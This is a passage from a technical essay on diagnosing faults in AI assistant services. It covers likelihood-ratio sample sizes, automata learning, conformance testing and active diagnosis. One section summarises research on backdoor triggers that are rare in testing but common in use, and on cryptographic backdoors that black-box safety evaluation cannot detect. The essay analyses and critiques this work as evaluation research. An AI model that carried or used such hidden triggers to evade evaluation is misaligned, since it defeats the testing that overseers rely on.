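Suppose now that a routing fault sends 0.8% of all requests to a bad server, where the failure rate is 8%. An investigator who sees only the service as a whole would be looking for a rise from 5% to

0.05 + 0.008 × 0.03 = 5.024%

The divergence is now about 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ nats per request, so reaching 100 to 1 takes about 7.6 million requests. Even with that many, the result would mean little, because a slight change in what users ask could easily move the failure rate by more than 0.024 percentage points.

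If the log identifies the server, and the operator already suspects the right one, 570 affected requests are enough. Collecting that many takes about 71,000 requests in total, less than a hundredth of the 7.6 million. The gap is this large because, for small differences, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates. Halving the affected share therefore quadruples the total number of requests needed if the log does not identify the server, but only doubles it if the log does.

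A single user can be better placed to detect the fault than someone watching the overall failure rate. If routing is sticky and all her requests go to the bad server, she needs 570 requests to detect it. At fifty requests a day, that takes eleven or twelve days, provided the fault lasts that long.

### Faults that come and go

Under the classical labels, a run counts as faulty forever once a fault has occurred. A numerical fault that appears only when a server is busy doesn't fit this description well. In *Intermittent fault diagnosability of discrete event systems*, Boussif, Ghazel and Basilio (2020) say that intermittent faults are among the most challenging to detect and isolate, and that most production systems have them.

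*Diagnosability of Repairable Faults* requires the observer to detect each fault within a bounded time and before its repair. Checking whether a system meets this condition is PSPACE-complete. If the system is diagnosable for both faults and repairs, an observer can also count the faults reliably.

*Detection, Isolation and Diagnosability Analysis of Intermittent Faults in Stochastic Systems* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2014) treats the deadline statistically, for machines with noisy continuous measurements. Its method compares the measurements with a model's predictions over a sliding window, using one hypothesis test to detect when the fault appears and another to detect when it disappears. The window has to be long enough to distinguish the fault from noise, but no longer than the shortest episode. The method assumes that the engineer knows the fault's minimum size and duration, which few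 people investigating a language model would know.

The same constraint applies to counting bad answers. If an episode affects forty of a user's requests, the expected evidence is 40 × 0.0081 ≈ 0.32 nats, or odds of about 1.4 to 1, so she can't realistically confirm the episode from her failure count before it ends. An operator might be able to confirm it by pooling the requests of everyone on the same server during the episode.

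### Same failure rate, same distribution

Two faults can have the same failure rate and still be distinguishable. Suppose that a fifth of all queries refer back to earlier conversation. A dropped history raises the failure rate on those queries to 20% and leaves the others at 5%, while lowered effort raises it to 8% on all queries. Both faults give 8% overall, so the total number of failures can't separate them. The prompts are in the log, however, and the investigator can count failures for the two types of query separately. When the true cause is a dropped history, the divergence between the two explanations is then

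0.2 × 0.0714 + 0.8 × 0.0070 ≈ 0.020 nats

per request, and about 230 requests give expected odds of 100 to 1.

More data is useless for telling two faults apart only when both give the same probability to every possible log under the prompts available to the investigator. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1 for each log and the divergence is zero, so the odds between the two faults do not change, however many requests are logged.

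One more logged field can change this. Suppose the two faults produce identically distributed text, but cache misses occur in 30% of requests with a dropped history and in 10% with lowered effort. If the log records cache misses, each miss multiplies the odds of a dropped history by 3, and each request without one multiplies them by 0.78. The divergence becomes

0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154 nats

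so about 30 requests are enough. An unreliable field can thus separate faults that no amount of text could. In general, the divergence for the extended log equals the divergence for the text plus the average divergence of the new field given the text. Neither term can be negative, which is the statistical counterpart of the earlier result that added entries never harm diagnosability.

### Requests that depend on each other

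Suppose the programmer finds ten failures in one conversation and multiplies their ratios. She gets 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110, apparently strong evidence of a fault. But if the assistant wrote "local" once and then kept to it, the other nine failures follow from the first whether or not there is a fault. The correct ratio for each request uses probabilities that take the earlier ones into account:

P(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1}, fault) / P(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1}, healthy)

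For the nine repetitions, this ratio is close to 1, and the ten failures together are worth little more than 1.6.

Most cases are less extreme. A correction from survey statistics multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per session and ρ is the correlation between failures within a session. With 20 requests per session and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so 570 requests become about 2,700. Sampling new sessions is therefore more informative than sampling more requests from each session. Failures in separate sessions can also be correlated if the sessions share a busy server or a difficult project, and adding more sessions from the same afternoon does not remove that correlation.

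### Many candidate faults

If an investigator tests a single fault chosen in advance, a healthy system has at most a 1% chance of ever producing a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 in favor of that fault, even if the investigator checks after every request. This follows from Ville's inequality, because each request to a healthy system leaves the ratio's expected value unchanged: 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × (0.92/0.95) = 1. An investigator who tests a long list of possible faults has more chances to be misled.

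With twenty candidates, the chance that at least one reaches 100 to 1 by accident could be as high as 20%. Raising the threshold to 2,000 to 1 brings that limit back to 1%. This requires about 940 affected requests instead of 570, a modest increase because the number of requests grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

The same correction applies to the routing fault if the operator doesn't know which server is bad. If each server takes 0.8% of the traffic, there are 125 to test, and the threshold rises to 12,500 to 1. The operator needs about 1,170 requests from the bad server, or 146,000 across all servers. That is twice as many as before but still far below 7.6 million. The operator must correct for every comparison made, including quick looks at a chart. If a spike on one server prompted the test, fresh requests from that server give more reliable evidence than the spike itself.

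Raising the threshold guards against blaming a fault when the assistant is healthy, but isolating the fault also requires evidence against the other faults. The sample size depends on the fault whose outputs are most similar to the true fault's. Suppose one fault raises the failure rate to 8% and another raises it to 7%, and the two are otherwise indistinguishable. If the first is the true fault, the divergence between them is about 0.00074 nats per request, so an investigator needs about 6,250 affected requests to favour it by 100 to 1. That is eleven times as many as it takes to show that the assistant isn't healthy.

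## Diagnosis without a model of the system

The sample sizes above are valid only if the investigator knows how a healthy assistant behaves and how each fault would change the log. In the classical theory, the verifier must also know every state and transition of the system, including the faulty ones. Kwong and Yonge-Mallo (2015), in *Fault Diagnosis in Discrete-Event Systems with Incomplete Models*, point out that engineers often get their models by simplifying a continuous system or working backwards from input-output data, so the models may lack some of the system's real behaviour. Bollig calls a system a black box if it has no reliable model and observers know it only through its runs. A commercial language model is close to a black box for its users. Its operator has the code and weights but no list of everything the model will do.

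### Faults nobody has listed

Suppose the investigator's model contains the runs L̂, while the real system can produce the runs L. With log w in hand, she works out

Ê(w) = { s in L̂ : P(s) = w }

If L̂ omits the fault that occurred, this set may be empty. An empty set is useful because it shows that the model is incomplete. In *Fault Diagnosis in Discrete-Event Systems*, Yeung and Kwong used this idea to build a "learning diagnoser", which fills in missing parts of the model using mismatches between expected and actual output. But if a listed fault happens to explain the same log, the set is not empty and the investigator gets no warning that the model is incomplete.

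With unrestricted sampling, a log of text can never rule out every candidate, since a healthy model could have written anything. The only sign that the true fault is missing from the list is that every listed candidate makes the log very improbable. A likelihood ratio does not show this, because it only compares candidates with each other. Suppose a healthy assistant fails on 5% of requests, the one listed fault predicts 8%, and an unlisted fault is causing 20%. After about 67 requests, the expected evidence favours the listed fault over a healthy assistant by 100 to 1. To notice the mistake, the investigator has to compare the listed fault's prediction of about five failures with the thirteen in the log.

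Engineers can diagnose a system without a list of faults by describing only its correct behaviour. *Automata Learning Enabling Model-Based Diagnosis* (Muškardin, Pill et al., 2021) explains this approach, known as a weak fault model. The engineer specifies what each component does when it works and allows a broken component to do anything. A diagnosis is a smallest set of components whose failure would make the log consistent with the specification. It identifies the broken components but not what is wrong with them.

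This approach suits some parts of a language model service well. A tokeniser has one correct output for each prompt, and an operator can compare a server's forward pass with a trusted implementation, whatever the bug turns out to be. The approach doesn't work for habits trained into the weights, because nobody has a specification of the right answer to every prompt to compare them with.

Engineers can also train a classifier on past data instead of building a formal model, as *Machine learning-based approach for online fault Diagnosis of Discrete Event System* (2022) describes. But a classifier trained to identify faults from past cases can't identify a type of fault that those cases don't include.

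### What a finite experiment can establish

An investigator without a model could try to work one out by sending inputs and recording the outputs. In 1956 Edward Moore proved a limit on this for deterministic machines with finitely many states. As *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) recounts, he showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines that behave differently would have given the same results. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, another machine can match the first for N inputs and differ after that. An experiment can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but not a maximum.

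Even a small machine can be hard to explore. Moore's example was the combination lock. A lock with a four-digit code needs only five states, one for each stage of progress, but someone who doesn't know the code may have to try 10,000 sequences. A phrase that triggers a hidden behavior in a language model is hard to find for the same reason. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a three-token trigger is one of 10¹⁵ possible sequences.

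Strictly speaking, Moore's theorem doesn't apply to a single call to a model with deterministic decoding, because the maximum context length makes the number of possible prompts finite. A context of 1,000 tokens with the same vocabulary allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

### Testing under a size bound

If the tester can put an upper bound on a black-box machine's size, a finite set of tests can determine whether it behaves as its specification says. The study of such tests is called conformance testing. The tester first chooses a fault domain, the set of machines that the black box might be, which is usually every machine with at most m states.

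Take a turnstile, an example that Vaandrager and Melse also use. It has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it without any visible response, and a push on the bar then lets one person through. Suppose that it locks again afterwards, and that extra coins have no effect. Three tests are enough to check it:

- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

Any turnstile that has at most two states and gives the right responses to these eight inputs will give the right responses forever.

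The tests come from the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow devised independently. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) writes it as

T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

P is a set of input sequences, here "nothing" and "coin", that together reach every state in the specification. W is a set of sequences, here a single push, that tell the states apart. Between a sequence from P and one from W, the tester inserts every possible sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, where k is the number of extra states the black box might have. The three tests above are for k = 0.

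A turnstile that jams open after its second customer passes all three tests. It has four states, two more than the specification: locked before the first customer, unlocked for the first customer, locked before the second, and open from the second coin onwards, since every later push lets somebody through. With k = 2, the method adds the test "coin, push, coin, push, push", and the last push exposes the fault by letting a third person through without a coin.

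The middle part of the formula makes the number of tests grow exponentially with k. With ten kinds of input, there are 11 middle sequences for k = 0, 11,111 for k = 3 and about 10¹¹ for k = 10. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as the measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box, and describes this exponential growth as unavoidable. But small values of k are hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse observe that one additional on-off variable can double the number of states, so a single overlooked variable could give an implementation of a 20-state specification 20 extra states.

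Vaandrager and Melse propose a more realistic assumption, which limits how deep the extra states lie instead of how many there are. Every state of the black box must be within k inputs of a point that the specification's own access sequences reach. The number of extra states this permits grows exponentially with k. They prove that the W-method and several related methods already give complete tests for this larger class of systems, so testers who use them get the stronger guarantee without extra tests. Three other well-known methods do not always provide it. A system with a flag that ordinary use sets within a step or two meets the assumption for small k, but a combination lock with a long code does not.

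Depth depends on what the tester counts as an input. The history-dropping bug in Anthropic's coding assistant occurred only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. No sequence of prompts sent in quick succession will trigger it, but a tester who also counts "wait for over an hour" as an input can reach it in one step.

All these guarantees are for deterministic machines. A model that samples its tokens can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so the tester has to repeat each test and accept a statistical result.

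### Learning the model from queries

Conformance testing needs a specification to test against. Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, constructs one by asking a teacher questions. The learner can ask how the machine responds to a particular input sequence, and it can propose a complete machine and ask whether it is right. If not, the teacher supplies a counterexample. (In Angluin's original version the machine only accepts or rejects sequences, and later versions handle other outputs.)

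For the turnstile, the learner records how it responds to a push after different histories:

| Inputs so far | Response to a push |
|---|---|
| None | Locked |
| Coin | Free |
| Push | Locked |
| Coin, coin | Free |
| Coin, push | Locked |

The learner treats histories with the same response as the same state until something separates them. Its table has two kinds of row, so the learner proposes a two-state machine. For the turnstile that jams, a teacher would reply with the counterexample "coin, push, coin, push, push", and the learner would extend its table and try again. According to *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025), the total running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof of L\*.

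Nobody can act as the teacher for a real black box, because the teacher must already know the answer. In practice, researchers replace the second kind of question with conformance tests, as *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains. The polynomial running time then applies to only part of the process, and the learned machine is only as reliable as the assumed limit on its size.

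Muškardin and colleagues adapt this method to diagnosis by treating each fault as one more input. During learning, the algorithm can inject a fault just as it would press a button, and observe what changes. The learned model therefore covers both normal and faulty behaviour. To diagnose a log, they look for every run of the model that matches it once the fault injections are deleted. These runs form the set E(w), computed from a learned model.

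An operator could do something similar with a test copy of the programmer's assistant, using switches that drop the history or lower the effort, but a user has no such switches. The operator would have to group prompts and answers into a few kinds, because the method can't handle very large input alphabets. The learned model also grows exponentially with the number of faults that can be active at once. Fault injection shows what a fault does to the log, but only if somebody has thought of that fault first.

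### Automata from networks and agents

Researchers have used L* to extract automata from recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts them from recorded runs alone, and handles inputs that are lists of decimal numbers instead of symbols from a small alphabet.

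For language models, the closest attempt so far works on the agent around the model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduced each step in an agent's trace to a type of activity, such as "search" or "edit", and merged all points that follow the same activity. The resulting state machine shows which activities can follow which. Across twelve public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states.

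On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, one machine built from the traces of four models could replay all of those traces in full. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure more than the model does. The replay result alone is weak evidence, since a machine that contains the transitions of all four models will accept their traces. Stronger evidence is that machines built separately for each model had nearly the same states and shared 80–92% of their transitions. If the structure does come mostly from the product layer, this kind of machine might reveal a change in the tools but miss a change in the model's weights when its name stays the same.

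Whether a trace fitted the machine did not help predict failure. How often a run visited each state, and how unusual its steps were, predicted failure with an AUC of up to 0.94. The signal was weaker with only part of a trace. On one coding agent, an online monitor ranked failing runs above passing ones with an AUC of 0.66 after about a quarter of the run. These methods detect failures without identifying their causes.

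Cho and colleagues say they recover a summary of the observed traces, not the process that generated them. Examples of what a system did are not enough to identify that process, because they don't show what the system can't do. Observing rare behaviour can also take many traces. For one agent with 51 transitions, about 693 traces give a 95% chance of seeing every transition at least once, provided each appears in at least 1% of traces. If the rarest appears in one trace in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 69,000 traces.

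Without a model, an investigator can't establish from data alone that a system is diagnosable, because by Moore's argument some larger machine fits the same data and hides the fault later. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) studies a related question in control. Many models fit any finite set of observations, so it also uses a list of behaviours known to be impossible, which rules some models out. Showing that a system is not diagnosable is easier if the investigator knows a limit on its size. By Rintanen's bound, 36 log entries after a fault are always enough to diagnose it in a diagnosable system with nine states. If an operator plants f1 in one copy of the toy assistant and f2 in another, and the two logs are still identical 37 entries later, that proves {f1} is not diagnosable.

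### Different weights, same function

Even an investigator who could try every input and wait forever would learn only how the system behaves. Two systems that respond identically to every input are called behaviourally equivalent, and no outside experiment can tell them apart, however different they are inside.

A tiny neural network shows how easily this happens. It has one input x and two hidden units, and r(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

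f(x) = v₁ · r(w₁x) + v₂ · r(w₂x)

| Network | w₁ | v₁ | w₂ | v₂ | f(3) | f(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Hidden units swapped | −1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Fault in the first layer | 2 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Fault in the second layer | 1 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |

Swapping the hidden units changes all four weights but not the function, because the same two terms are just added in the other order. On real hardware, the new order can change the rounding slightly, but so can a change in batch size. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has 1000! possible orderings, or about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷. So it makes no sense to ask, from outside, whether the fault is in unit 1 or unit 2.

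In the last two rows, one fault doubles a weight in the first layer and the other doubles a weight in the second. Both turn the first term into 4 · r(x), so the two damaged networks give the same output for every input. An outside observer can determine exactly how the function has changed and still not know which layer to repair.

Faults at different levels of the system can also produce the same outputs. If altered weights double every score that a language model gives its tokens, the softmax produces the same probabilities as if the operator had halved the temperature. No amount of text could then distinguish a fault in the weights from a fault in serving. Log-probabilities could, if the interface computes them before applying the temperature, because only the doubled scores would change them. An operator could also compare the weight file with a saved copy.

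### Faults that tests rarely trigger

Outside tests can also miss a fault that does change the function if the inputs that reveal it are rare in testing but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how badly this can mislead an evaluator.

The evaluator draws m inputs at random from a test distribution and observes the outputs. The model may contain a trigger, a hidden condition that is true for a share ε of test inputs at most, but for a share δ or more of the inputs in real use. Whenever the condition is false, the faulty model behaves exactly like a safe one. L is the difference in average loss between triggered and ordinary inputs, where loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad an output is. The evaluator wants to estimate the average loss in real use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error for at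 least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the probability that all m tests miss a trigger of frequency ε. If they all miss it, the safe and faulty models produce the same log, and the evaluator has no basis for choosing between two answers that differ by δL.

Suppose one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a fifth of inputs in real use do, and the faulty model always fails on them while the safe model never does. After 1,000 tests, the chance that none contained the trigger is still 90%, and the bound is about 4.5 percentage points. The actual error is larger than the bound, because when no test contains the trigger, even an estimate halfway between the two models' failure rates in real use is off by 10 percentage points whichever model it is.

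Such gaps between testing and use can arise without malice. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows. An automated test that never pauses has ε = 0 for Anthropic's history-dropping bug, but a programmer who takes a long lunch break may trigger the bug every day.

To include the trigger at least once with probability 1 − η, it is enough to run

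m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

tests, because the chance of missing it every time is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). For a trigger in one test input in 10,000 and a 95% chance of detection, η is 0.05 and m is ln(20) × 10,000, or about 30,000. Srivastava's theorem calls this number a requirement, although the proof shows only that it is sufficient. At such small values of ε the difference is negligible, since the exact minimum is 29,956.

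Those 30,000 tests detect the fault only if a single triggered answer can reveal it. Srivastava assumes this by requiring that the faulty model's triggered outputs never match the safe model's. If the trigger only raised the failure rate from 5% to 8%, a single triggered answer would provide almost no evidence of the fault.

Srivastava also gives a bound for evaluators who choose each test in light of earlier answers. It uses a trigger set scattered at random, so that every new prompt has the same chance ε of hitting it. Such a trigger is, on average, just as rare in real use, and the bound shrinks to (εL/4)(1 − mε). For ε = 1/10,000, that is at most 0.0025 percentage points, too little to worry most evaluators. The argument that a trigger can be common in use and also hidden from adaptive testing therefore rests on a separate cryptographic result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,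 a model can contain a trigger that someone with a secret key can set off at will, while no outsider with realistic computing power can distinguish the model from a safe one. Srivastava notes that these are worst-case constructions and that typical trained models need not contain anything like them.

### Does looking inside remove the limit?

Srivastava contrasts these limits with white-box probing, in which the evaluator reads the model's internals with a probe, a program that reports whether the hidden condition is true. The probe's quality γ is 1 if it never errs and 0 if it is no better than guessing. Srivastava's theorem puts the number of samples that suffice to estimate the average loss in real use to within ε_R, except with probability η, at

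18 / (γ²ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

The trigger's rarity in testing no longer appears in the formula, so probing seems to bypass the limit. But the white-box evaluator also gets samples from real use, which the black-box evaluator did not have. With those samples, a black-box evaluator could simply grade the outputs and take the average. By an inequality that Srivastava uses elsewhere in the paper, this takes

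ln(2/η) / (2ε_R²)

samples. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, that is 738 samples, compared with about 39,500 for a perfect probe. Both numbers are upper limits, and a more careful analysis might lower the second a good deal. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that reading the internals helped. Access to real use is enough to explain the improvement.

The probing method grades only test outputs and runs the probe on inputs from real use, a potential advantage for an operator who is not allowed to read customers' conversations. But it needs triggered inputs among the tests to estimate how harmful triggered answers are. If one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger, 39,500 tests include about four triggered inputs, yet the proof treats this sample as if it contained thousands. Collecting even 738 triggered inputs would take about 7.4 million tests. The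 formula that corrects for an imperfect probe is also wrong, because its proof omits a factor equal to the trigger's frequency.

White-box access may still be useful, and experiments with planted faults can measure its benefit directly. The theorem assumes a working probe whose error rates the evaluator knows. To measure those rates, someone must already know what the hidden condition is and have examples in which it is true, and there are no such examples for a fault that nobody has thought of.

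## Choosing inputs that separate the causes

So far the programmer has mostly read an existing log. She can also open a fresh session, raise the effort setting or send the conversation through the API, and see whether the model still writes "local". This is active diagnosis, in which the investigator chooses inputs or settings to separate the candidate faults.

A good choice of input can save a great deal of work. With failure rates of 5% and 8%, an investigator needed about 570 affected requests to expect odds of 100 to 1. Suppose she finds a kind of prompt on which a healthy assistant still fails 5% of the time but a faulty one fails 60% of the time. The divergence is then

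0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95) ≈ 1.14 nats

per request, and about four requests are enough.

### Controllers that expose faults

In the heating system described earlier, nobody could detect a valve stuck open, because the controller never ran a healthy pump against a closed valve. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) solves this kind of problem by changing the controller. Its example has a pump, a valve and a single sensor that reports whether there is flow. The controller has to start the pump and open the valve when there is demand, and stop the pump and close the valve when demand ends, but it may give each pair of commands in either order.

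| Order of commands | Readings if the valve has stuck open |
|---|---|
| Start pump, open valve, close valve, stop pump | Flow continues after "close valve" |
| Open valve, start pump, stop pump, close valve | The same as for a healthy valve |

In the second order, the pump is already off when the controller signals the valve to close, so there is no flow whether or not the valve closes. Both orders meet the demand, but only the first lets an observer diagnose the fault.

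A controller can forbid some events, such as its own commands, but not others, such as faults. Sampath and colleagues look for the controller that forbids as little as possible while making every fault diagnosable. In the example, this controller still permits the second order, as long as the pump starts before the valve opens the next time. If the valve has stuck open, flow then appears as soon as the pump starts. The extra freedom can delay the diagnosis, so the designer must decide how much delay is acceptable.

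Blocking too many events can also make a fault undiagnosable. Suppose event d occurs after a fault and event c occurs otherwise. A controller that blocks both stops the system before the logs from the two cases can differ.

The product layer of a coding assistant could use the same idea. In the toy example with fresh and back-referring queries, a dropped history could go unnoticed as long as the user asked only fresh queries. If the product sent its own back-referring query every ten turns and logged the answer, the merged class of dropped history and lowered effort would again be diagnosable under the original definition.

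Designing such a controller can take a lot of computation. Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, note that active diagnosis is EXPTIME-complete, so every general method takes exponential time on some systems. For systems built from several modules, they give conditions under which an engineer can design a local controller for each module without building a model of the whole system. They say no earlier work had treated active diagnosis of modular systems. The method assumes that if a shared event is observable in one module, it is observable in every other module where it occurs. A commercial service may not meet this condition, because a cache miss can affect the product layer but appear only in the server's telemetry.

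### Which test to run first

Someone repairing a broken circuit usually can't redesign it, but can choose which wire to measure next. A rule for this choice comes from de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*. Their program first works out the candidates, which are the sets of broken components that would explain the readings so far. (Raymond Reiter published a logical theory of diagnosis based on similar reasoning in the same year.) It then gives each candidate a probability, based on how often each component fails, and measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy H of these probabilities, calculated in the same way as for next tokens. If a measurement x could have the outcomes v₁, v₂ and so on, the expected entropy afterwards is

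H_e(x) = Σ_k p(x = v_k) · H(x = v_k)

where H(x = v_k) is the entropy that would remain after outcome v_k. The rule is to take the measurement with the lowest expected entropy.

Four inverters are connected in a row, and each turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The input is 1, so the output should also be 1, but it is 0. If all four are equally likely to fail, the best wire to measure is the one in the middle, because the result eliminates about half of the likely candidates. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, the wire directly after it is a slightly better choice.

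The rule looks only one measurement ahead. De Kleer and Williams considered planning whole sequences of measurements but found that this took too much computation. Even listing the candidates can be difficult, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of components, as Siddiqi and Huang point out.

Two of the rule's assumptions don't suit language models. The rule assumes that measuring doesn't affect the device, but a test question becomes part of the conversation and can influence later answers. It also assumes that a measured value stays the same, which excludes intermittent faults. *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis*, by Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, drops the second assumption in a related method for debugging programs that may have several intermittent faults. The method chooses tests one at a time from an existing suite and estimates the entropy from a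 subset of the possible diagnoses to keep the computation manageable.

### Measuring the effect of an intervention

The programmer can't measure the values that pass between the stages inside a language model service, but she can change something and see whether the failure persists. Boman defines a quantity called stage sensitivity for such experiments. Let err be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an acceptable one, Y the normal answer, and Y_j the answer after an intervention at stage j. Then

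Δ_j = average of err(Y) − average of err(Y_j)

and the system is sensitive to the intervention if Δ_j is not zero. If the assistant uses the wrong time zone in 40% of sessions normally and in 10% at high effort, Δ is 0.30.

Because the answers are random, she has to estimate both averages from repeated runs. With 50 sessions in each condition, the standard error of that 0.30 difference is about 0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the intervention reduced the error rate only from 8% to 5%, she would need about 540 sessions in each condition for the difference to reach two standard errors. For his planned experiments, Boman proposes using the same test items in both conditions so that differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison.

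The possible interventions depend on the investigator's access. The table combines Boman's four kinds with changes to the settings, which belong to the product layer.

| Target | Intervention | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Rewrite or re-encode the prompt | Any |
| Settings | Fix the effort level or the model version | API, or a product that exposes them |
| Token selection | Change the temperature or the selection rule | API that offers the option |
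| Written reasoning | Supply, remove or corrupt reasoning text | API, in part |
| Forward pass | Replace or switch off particular activations | Weights |

Boman uses letter counting to show what re-encoding can establish. Suppose the codec cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which contain 1, 0 and 2 r's. A model could in principle store the number of r's in every token and add them up, so cutting the word into tokens doesn't destroy the information. If the model counts correctly when the user puts spaces between the letters, it is sensitive to how the word is represented, but this doesn't show that tokenisation lost the answer. The spaces also change the text. A cleaner test would use different tokens that decode to exactly the same text, which is possible only if the interface accepts token numbers directly.

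The ideal test of whether token selection caused an error holds the scores fixed and changes only the rule that picks a token. An outsider can approximate this by rerunning the prompt at a lower temperature. If the error disappears, the model had probably given the wrong token a low score and sampled it anyway. The two runs are directly comparable only up to the first token where they differ, because later scores depend on different preceding text.

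Tests of reasoning text need more controls. Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with answers that follow the model's own reasoning, a correct line of reasoning, the same reasoning with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text controls for length, since extra tokens give the model more computation, which might improve its answers whatever the tokens contain. If the small error changes the final answer, the later computation must depend on the reasoning text. If a service encrypts its models' reasoning, customers can put a line of reasoning into the prompt but can't edit the model's own.

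Someone with the weights can also replace the activations at a chosen layer and position with those from another run. Boman says this can test a hypothesis about the mechanism only if the researcher has an independent reason to choose that layer and position. He has not yet reported results from these interventions.

### Why a positive effect does not identify the fault

A positive Δ_j shows that the intervention reduces errors. Boman stresses that stage j may still not be the only root cause, because the stages interact and changing an early stage also changes everything after it.

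An intervention can also compensate for a fault somewhere else. Suppose a new line in the system prompt asks for short replies, so the assistant skips the check that would have caught the wrong time zone. Raising the effort setting may give it enough hidden reasoning to do the check anyway. The error rate falls, and the programmer wrongly concludes that someone had lowered the effort setting.

Sensitivities also don't measure each fault's share of the increase in errors. Suppose the short-reply line and a lowered effort setting raise the error rate from 10% to 40%, but only when combined. Undoing either one brings the rate back to 10%, so each has a Δ of 0.30, and the two add up to twice the actual increase. If either fault alone were enough to raise the rate to 40%, undoing just one would change nothing, and both would have a Δ of zero.

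### A table of signatures

Several tests can together identify a fault that none of them identifies alone. The programmer has three that take only a few minutes each:

- **Direct call:** send the full conversation to the model through the API, at high effort and without the product's system prompt.
- **High effort:** select high effort explicitly in the product and ask again in the same session.
- **Fresh session:** start a new session in the product, restate the decision to use UTC, and ask again.

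In the next table, 1 means that the failure persists and 0 means that it disappears.

| Fault | Direct call | High effort | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered effort | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dropped history | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad system prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each fault has a different signature, so the three results identify the fault if exactly one of the four is present. The last row assumes that the API serves the same changed weights as the product. If the results show that the system prompt is at fault, an operator can remove parts of it to find the harmful part, as Anthropic did in 2026.

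De Kleer and Williams's rule gives the best order for the tests. Suppose the programmer thinks that lowered effort is 50% likely, dropped history 25%, a bad system prompt 15% and changed weights 10%. The high-effort test divides the probability evenly, so she should run it first. If the failure persists, dropped history is now 50% likely and the fresh session is the best next test. In this order she needs 1.75 tests on average. If she began with the direct call and then tried a fresh session, she would need 2.55.

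The table leaves out two of her six original candidates. If unlucky sampling alone caused the bad answer, the failure will usually disappear in all three tests, giving 0, 0, 0. A numerical error on one server has no fixed signature, because each test may reach a different server.

The entries are also less clear-cut in practice, since most faults cause failures only some of the time. If a fault spoils 40% of answers, a single run still has a 60% chance of giving a good answer. The chance of six good answers in a row is less than 5%, so the investigator should run each test at least six times before entering a 0.

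### When two faults imitate a third

Now suppose the operator has lowered the effort setting, the product has also dropped her history, and either fault alone is enough to cause the failure. The failure then persists in any test that leaves at least one fault in place.

| Fault | Direct call | High effort | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered effort | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dropped history | 0 | 1 | 0 |
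| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad system prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two faults together produce the same results on these three tests as a bad system prompt does, so repeating the tests can't show which explanation is right. The programmer needs a test that removes both faults at once but keeps the system prompt, such as a fresh session at high effort. If the failure disappears, the system prompt alone was not the cause.

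The four faults can be present or absent in sixteen combinations, but these produce only five different signatures. The signature 0, 1, 1 fits five combinations, and 1, 1, 1 fits all eight that include changed weights. So an investigator who has identified changed weights still can't tell from these tests whether another fault is also present.

If faults are rare and independent, two will seldom occur together, so it is reasonable to suspect a single fault first. If lowered effort, dropped history and a bad system prompt each have a probability of 1%, the bad system prompt alone is about a hundred times as likely as the other two together. But a product that changes every week may have several faults at once, as Anthropic's coding assistant did in the spring of 2026. If the probabilities are instead 30%, 20% and 5%, lowered effort and dropped history together are about twice as likely as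 the bad system prompt alone.

Two faults can also hide each other. De Kleer and Williams illustrate this with a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders. Each multiplier should produce 6 and each adder 12.

| Component | Inputs | Correct output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | 3, 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | 2, 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Multiplier M3 | 2, 3 | 6 | 6 |
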